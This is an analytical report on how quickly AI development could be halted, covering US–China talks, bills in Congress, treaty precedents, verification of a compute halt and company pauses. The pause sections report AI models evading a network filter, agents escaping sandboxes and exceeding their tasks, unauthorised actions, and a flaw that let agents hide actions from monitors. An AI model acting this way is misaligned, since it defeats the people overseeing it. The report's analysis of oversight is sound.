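The US and China held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, and that the two sides set the next round for 27 November. Both governments' official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had just met in Washington, but their summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

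The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be the most specific commitment so far, but it rests on his account and, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, appeared in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024, before the Hugging Face attack, that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

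The incident channel was equally vague. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims of the dialogue are to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. These aims do not include limiting AI development, so the two governments have not yet reached the proposal stage on the scale used for the treaties.

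Trump's position is unclear. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. The trade conflict makes a deal harder. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the US tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips on 16 November, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

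The presidents have enough opportunities to agree. Their meeting in Shenzhen was the third of the year. A fourth was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

#### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill in Congress that could stop a dangerous project. It covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and requires audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its strongest provision, an "emergency order" that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

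Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, ten days after the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that they had already published a draft AI bill on 4 June, so the attack can't have inspired all of the July bill.

Their cooperation has since weakened. Trahan is reworking the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and wants to add audits for recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't accepted her changes. She released a summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

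Other members of Congress would go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement.

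None of this was close to becoming law. In mid-September, two senators were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, but *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. On 4 December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law.

Because of the elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January 2027. To pass a law, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate, and then Trump's signature. To override his veto, they would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. An override would require a much larger shift in Republican opinion than Congress has shown so far.

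Public opinion favours some kind of action. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, though many may have been thinking of electricity bills.

#### How much the attack sped things up

The attack seems to have helped produce voluntary promises within three months and many proposals within five, but no binding federal limit on AI development. The promises also had other causes, since AI companies' leaders were asking for more oversight by September.

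The chip restrictions show how fast the US government can act when it already has the legal power. A spying scandal around the AI chipmaker Nvidia broke on 29 October, and 18 days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies that rent restricted chips abroad. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would let the government act similarly fast against a dangerous training run, but Congress has to pass the act first.

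A worse incident might have more effect. The Hugging Face attack damaged no infrastructure that ordinary people depend on, and most voters could ignore it. Phil Aroneanu, who leads a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told AP that when opposition to regulation gives way, it will "break dramatically". He has an interest in saying so, but the Patriot Act is an example of such a change.

### Treaties that have no lead time

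The table includes only treaties that succeeded, which makes prevention look more achievable than it is. It omits the Baruch Plan, which resembles a ban on superintelligence more closely than any of those treaties, because countries never agreed to it. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the US proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The US offered to give up its own bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. The negotiations had effectively failed within two years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

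Some treaties stall for decades, before or after countries sign them. Countries began signing a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996, and thirty years later it hasn't entered into force. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea of a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons in 1993, but governments have never agreed to start real negotiations.

AI laws also fail. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a Utah bill on frontier AI that passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it before its main duties took effect. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC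 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

To include failures, the chance that prevention works within s years can be written as

P(s) = q × F(s)

where q is the chance that it ever succeeds and F(s) is the share of successes that take s years or less. Three of the five treaties in the table went from proposal to enforcement within ten years, which makes F(10) equal to 60%. If the Baruch Plan and the two stalled treaties count as failures, q is five in eight, and P(10) falls to three in eight, or 38%. These eight cases aren't a random sample, and a longer list of forgotten proposals would lower the figure further.

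Past cases may also overstate how long laws and treaties need. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could spend 24 years on it because they had no deadline. Governments that believed they had two years might work faster.

Negotiators also achieved several of the successes by asking for less. The IAEA inspects nuclear activity but doesn't own it, and the partial test ban let the superpowers keep testing underground. A treaty on superintelligence could likewise cover only the largest training runs. But if developers could still build superintelligence legally, the treaty would fail, whereas the test ban at least reduced fallout. This supports an expert's view in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

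### Estimates for a US law and a US–China agreement

The estimates below measure the time from early December 2026 until enforcement works. They assume success, so a planner still has to multiply by q. The law considered here would let the US government stop the building of superintelligence. A law that only requires audits and reports could come sooner.

| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
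| Binding US law | 6 months | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| US–China agreement | 1 year | 7 years | 13 years |

The low estimate for a US law assumes another, more serious warning shot. The new Congress would pass a law granting the emergency power soon after it meets in January, Trump would sign it, and the Commerce Department would be ready to use the power by June 2027. The Patriot Act suggests that Congress could act even faster.

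In the middle case, Trump refuses to sign and Congress can't override him. His term ends in January 2029, so a new president could sign a law that spring, and enforcement could begin by mid-2029 if officials prepare in advance. Trump could change his mind before then, since he has already accepted the idea of outside auditors. In the high case, the FRONTIER Act takes 7.3 years to go from proposal to enforcement, the same as the slowest duties in the EU AI Act, so enforcement begins in late 2033.

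For a US–China agreement, the low estimate is based on the test ban, which entered into force a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Matching that pace would require a crisis of that size and a limit that each country can check without inspectors. Negotiators in 1962 also had a head start of several years, which today's negotiators lack. The middle estimate is close to how long the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol took, and the high estimate is close to how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. These two estimates assume that somebody makes a formal proposal soon, and every year without one adds a year to them.

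A US law might provide some of that time, since it would bind most of the leading companies. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the US could begin a halt alone and negotiate while it lasts. If China is closer than he thinks, or steals the weights of an American model, the US would need the agreement almost as soon as the law.

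## Estimating how long it takes to verify a halt

A US–China agreement to stop building more capable AI would hold only if each government could check that the other had stopped. A country that halted while its rival continued in secret would fall behind and gain little safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rivals may refuse to limit their AI at all without a way to verify compliance. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow frontier development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

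A halt in the US alone would need many of the same checks, but American officials could enter a company's data centre without a foreign government's permission.

### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are running and whether anyone has a hidden site. They would start with the chips because frontier training takes a very large amount of hardware, while a training method fits on a small drive. Few companies can make that hardware. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

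Production records from these companies would help to limit how many chips could be missing:

unlocated chips = chips produced − chips found − chips scrapped

The result is only as accurate as the records, and it doesn't show whether the missing chips are in one secret data centre or spread across a thousand offices. Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that inspecting known sites more closely wouldn't show this either.

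### Methods that could start within weeks

Each government could declare its data centres and let inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could begin these inspections immediately if they give inspectors physical access.

Satellites can spot large new buildings, and electricity use can show whether a site is running. But a busy data centre may be doing only inference (running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks). Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods, which they call layers. Three rely on people, two on devices attached to data-centre hardware, and one on features inside the chips.

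The layers that rely on people (staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence) could be ready first because they need little new technology. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Suppose each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 92%, but if only 20 know, it is under 10%. Real chances would be lower if a government picked loyal staff and watched them. A secret project that used AI systems to do research would also need fewer people, so whistleblowing would become less reliable as AI research became more automated.

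A registry of existing chips would take longer because officials would have to trace past sales. In an interview with Nautilus, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian argues that most chips leave a long paper trail, since a business that hid a $10 million computer purchase from the tax authorities would lose large tax savings. Tracing these records should work well for ordinary companies, but it would help less with smuggled chips or with a government that wanted to hide its own.

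### Checking what the chips are running

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to distinguish inference from training, which creates or changes a model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says a developer might also have to prove, for example, that it is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests. The developer would want to do this without giving a rival its weights or code.

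Baker and colleagues describe two ways of doing so with devices outside the chips:

- **Network taps** copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared.
- **Power meters and other sensors** estimate how much computing a site has done. A small cluster that both sides trust then repeats some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for too little of the total, the site may be hiding something.

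Engineers could fit some versions of both to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around these methods until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

Estimates of how long it would take to develop ways to verify a halt are short but vague. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, estimates that reliable checks on data centres would be possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows one to two years for the technology, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

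The work was still at an early stage in 2026. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres, but it is a working draft and invites experts to point out its mistakes. Fithian also says in the Nautilus interview that the tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid. One to two years therefore looks optimistic for a system that could withstand a determined government.

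### Limits built into the chips

Some chips already have security features that could support verification, such as secure boot, which checks software before a chip runs it. Later versions could report a chip's location or record its work. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a government would have to trust chips from a rival's suppliers, and owners might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

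New features also can't be added until the next generation of chips, and factories then need time to make enough of those chips to replace the old stock. Built-in limits would therefore take several years to put in place, too long to begin a halt in 2027, but they might help maintain one.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act begins to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

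The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². The chip limit would therefore slow down anyone trying to break the outright ban, but it wouldn't stop someone from doing a smaller run without approval.

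To verify a halt, governments would have to find existing chips, move larger groups of them into monitored facilities, track new production and train inspectors. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers worked on tamper-resistant controls. Existing chips could still run current models. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because banning large training runs wouldn't stop AI from improving in other ways.

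Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though they expect to build up to the full agreement in stages. The halt could then last for decades, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They want it to cover every country. They estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

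### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a recommended plan, not a prediction, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the main dates: the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

Verification has to begin long before the 2035 pause. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, probably with checks that chips run only inference. Later, developers can train models in audited data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and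 accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips.

The AI Futures Project expects this system to track 98.5% of chips and assumes that building untrackable computing power would take about ten years. The scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the untracked 1.5% would be equivalent to about 3 million. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s makes slow progress because the legal projects have far more chips. A covert project of that size would be much more dangerous during a complete halt, when nobody else was advancing.

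The schedule has become a larger problem because Plan A's agreement begins in 2029, while its creators now expect SAR in 2027. If engineers began building the verification technology now, it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028, based on the estimate of one to two years. Lifland and colleagues now recommend an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement of this kind.

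### A pause built into the chip supply

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper on a pause of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Holliday explains in Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. They could still run existing models efficiently, and designers could make them accept only models that had passed safety tests.

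One possible design stores an approved model permanently in the chip's circuits. Three members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such chips already exist, but few companies want them because better models soon make the one in the chip outdated. If development paused, the chips would stay useful for longer.

The proposal depends most on verification in its first years, because inference-only chips take time to produce. Until there are enough of them, governments would have to register most existing chips and check that they were doing only inference. Owners would then phase out the old chips, except perhaps for some at internationally supervised research centres. According to the proposal, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

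A long halt would be easier to sustain this way than with permanent checks on chips that can also train models. The halt wouldn't start sooner, because the existing chips would need the same census and workload checks as under Plan A.

### Better algorithms make the task harder

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the number of chips needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

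C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months, to train GPT-6 Astra. The example below starts with 100,000 chips and keeps the length of the training run constant. Its two rates of progress are invented.

| Years after the halt begins | Chips needed if g is 3 | Chips needed if g is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 30,000 |
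| 5 | 410 | 13,000 |

The number would fall to MIRI's limit of 16 chips in about eight years at the faster rate and about twenty-two years at the slower one. Both periods would be longer if Astra's chips are more powerful than H100s, as they probably are.

Restricting research could slow this progress, but such a rule would be much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that monitoring declared chips can't stop a secret data centre from developing and using new algorithms. Inspectors could search the inputs and outputs of AI systems for forbidden research, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so they would have to monitor almost all chip clusters to be confident of finding it.

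The inspectors' job also depends on how dangerous existing models are when the halt begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) would allow inference on today's models because they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already built a model that was catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor how people used it, including on small clusters that could run it. A halt that started after SAR would therefore need far more intrusive checks than one that started before.

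#### Less time to respond

During Plan A's pause, companies could also keep adding chips, which would reduce the time available to respond to cheating. Gan models a leading country that stops while a rival six months behind continues. At first the rival needs twelve months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Computing power in the model doubles every six months even while both countries pause, so after two years a rival that started cheating would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

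Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on. Inspections every six months might catch a violation in time at first but not two years later. In Gan's main example, effective monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. These numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed costs and benefits for each country, but they suggest that a long halt should also limit the production of new training chips, as Fithian and Holliday's group proposes.

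### Why crude measures might be enough at first

Frontier training still takes so much hardware that a halt could begin before the most precise verification tools are ready. The Mint article estimates that training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection rather than one painting. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which makes large-scale cheating harder for China than for the US.

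*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry about 100 megabytes. This would make communication between racks 4,000 times slower and severely hamper training across many racks. Inference needs much less communication. For example, Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. With 100 H100-equivalents in each rack and four bytes per token, that comes to about 25 kilobytes a second per rack. Inspectors could check the cables by sight, and simple devices could confirm how much data passed through.

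Cutting the connections between racks wouldn't stop smaller training runs. At the speed assumed earlier, one rack could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than four months, but it would take over thirty years to reach 10²⁶, the FRONTIER Act's level. Cutting the connections would therefore stop today's largest runs, but it would become less useful as algorithms improved or researchers learned to train across slow connections.

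Governments could also halt production of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because so few factories make them, and judges that secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today. It finds no cluster size at which chip tracking fundamentally fails, although the chips needed to reach a smaller threshold are easier to obtain outside the agreement. A production halt would limit how many chips a cheat could get, but inspectors would still have to find those already sold.

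### After three months, one year and five years

The estimates below measure time from when both governments begin a serious effort and admit inspectors. They are rough judgements, and the five-year row assumes that governments also limit production of chips that can be used for training.

| Time | What inspectors could probably verify | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | The largest declared data centres have stopped frontier training, because inspectors have checked the cables and installed cameras | Undeclared sites, smaller training runs and research on algorithms |
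| One year | Most chips are in a registry, new chips go only to approved buyers, and early workload checks operate at some large sites | Missing chips from earlier sales, and cheating designed to fool the new tools |
| Five years | Tested workload checks cover nearly all known large sites, and inference-only chips have replaced many older ones | Small clusters that better algorithms have made dangerous |

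After three months, the US could be fairly confident that its own companies had stopped frontier training. A US–China halt could begin with the same checks, but each government would rely heavily on its intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. Confidence would then depend on whether the registry and workload checks improved faster than the number of chips needed for dangerous training fell.

Governments can develop the tools to check workloads while they negotiate a law or treaty, so this work need not add to the time the negotiations take. If they wait for an agreement first, a halt that needs reliable workload checks would start at least one to two years later.

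## What company pauses can do within weeks

Voluntary slowing is the form of prevention that can start soonest. A company can stop its own training runs the day it decides to, while even a hurried US law would take about six months. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried voluntary slowing in 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. A second reason for slowing down, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. *Path to Astra*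 (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Some of the slowdown lasted beyond the pause because OpenAI now monitors far more of its research. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

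The second pause began on 20 September. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a model in training got past a weak network filter and questioned an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* instead links the pause to reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites.

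This pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The company announced the restart on 23 October. In the meantime, it had told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and some had reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws.

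OpenAI also held back a finished product. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Development continued, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model among the results OpenAI published in November.

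### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the pause to two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei said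 it would extend the training delay if its safety work wasn't good enough by January.

The same announcement introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt.

| Measure | Length | What continued | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
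| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | METR and Redwood Research studied the attack, but OpenAI decided when to restart |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Customer products, which use separate systems | METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes by late October |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date known | Work on later models | OpenAI ran the tests itself |
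| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, existing products | The share prospectus mentions a delay, but gives no way to check the original date |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | Safety, alignment and security work | Anthropic has announced no outside check |

The unverified fixes matter because METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

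### From the July letter to proposed laws

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for the means to slow down later, rather than an immediate slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, as companies, endorsed the letter within hours.

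*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into a three-step plan in September. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for alignment researchers to learn much from them, but he argues that "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk.

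The second step needs government help because competitors that agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, which lets others monitor the company but doesn't slow it down.

In his November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary steps to legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives the details of his five principles:

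1. Companies assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. A government agency or licensed auditor tests the models, and a regulator can block a dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. A new model that is significantly more powerful may not help improve later models for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend this period, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
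5. The law slows frontier development itself, either by capping the computing power spent on making AI more capable or by requiring stronger safeguards at each level of capability. Amodei prefers the second method.

Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

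#### Measuring thresholds by perplexity

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives results on the company's own code. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

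| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have, for example, a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

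Pachocki admits that the measure also has a serious gap, because teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Companies also use different test data, so a regulator couldn't simply compare their published numbers.

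### How much time these measures add

If the leading company delays its next model while its closest rival carries on as before, the first dangerous system arrives later by the length of the delay or the company's lead, whichever is shorter. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's view that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic delays by six weeks and leads by two months, its delay could add the full six weeks. If it leads by three weeks, the delay adds three, and if another company is already ahead, it adds nothing.

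If all the leading companies waited six weeks, the gain would be six weeks no matter which company was ahead. In the earlier example, with the risk spread evenly over the first year, this would lower the chance of SAR within a year from 23% to about 20%. Both the six-week gain and the reduction in risk are upper limits, because a company that continues smaller experiments during a delay can make up some of the lost time. The same applies to the 25 days from OpenAI's two pauses.

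A waiting period works differently, since the company can keep using its previous model. If a new model would make research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/r) days

for each generation of models, provided the next model isn't finished before the wait ends. The table adds up the delay over four generations.

| Waiting period | Each model makes research 1.2 times as fast | 2 times | 10 times |
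|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 days | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 60 days | 40 days | 4 months | 7 months |
| 90 days | 2 months | 6 months | 11 months |

The first column is probably closest to the present. Three successive 1.2-fold gains would produce roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic. Anthropic's 14-day rule would then delay the company by only two or three days per model. The delay grows as AI takes over more of the research, which fits Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

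Alignment research gets a further benefit because safety researchers can use the new model straight away. If the model doubles the speed of research, they can do 120 days' worth of work at the old pace during a 60-day wait, while capabilities researchers do 60. This helps only with the parts of alignment that AI can speed up.

A company that adopts a long wait alone will soon lose its lead. If it leads by three months and each new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets it back 30 days per generation, so rivals catch up after three generations. After that, its waiting no longer delays the frontier.

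The same limit applies to the US as a whole. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Even if a follower needs longer than the length of the lead to catch up, as in Gan's model, the US would probably have to widen its lead or bring China into the agreement to gain two years.

### The critics and the companies' answers

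Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the pretraining delay had happened. Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the old and new dates. The critic still believes the company moved something, because it also disclosed the delay in its 26 October share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has no such backing. A company can also decide for itself whether a particular job counts as safety or capabilities work.

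Amodei responds that embedded evaluators could check such promises, and that self-regulation isn't enough. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

A limit would be even harder to check from abroad. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that satellites could count the missiles covered by the American-Soviet SALT treaties, but nobody outside a data centre can measure a rate of self-improvement. A waiting period is easier to verify than a rate because, if the logs were complete, an evaluator inside the company could look up when a model finished training and which jobs used it.

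The companies also decide for themselves when they have done enough. OpenAI judged that its safeguards justified restarting in October, and Anthropic will judge its own progress in January. Both would prefer common standards. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies are making comparable ones. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over them.

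Rivals meanwhile kept releasing models, including four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google DeepMind's head had endorsed the plan in Amodei's September essay within two days, but that support didn't amount to a promise to wait. Anthropic also released a new model ten days after the essay, and two more on 9 November. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure broad compliance, including by rivals. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

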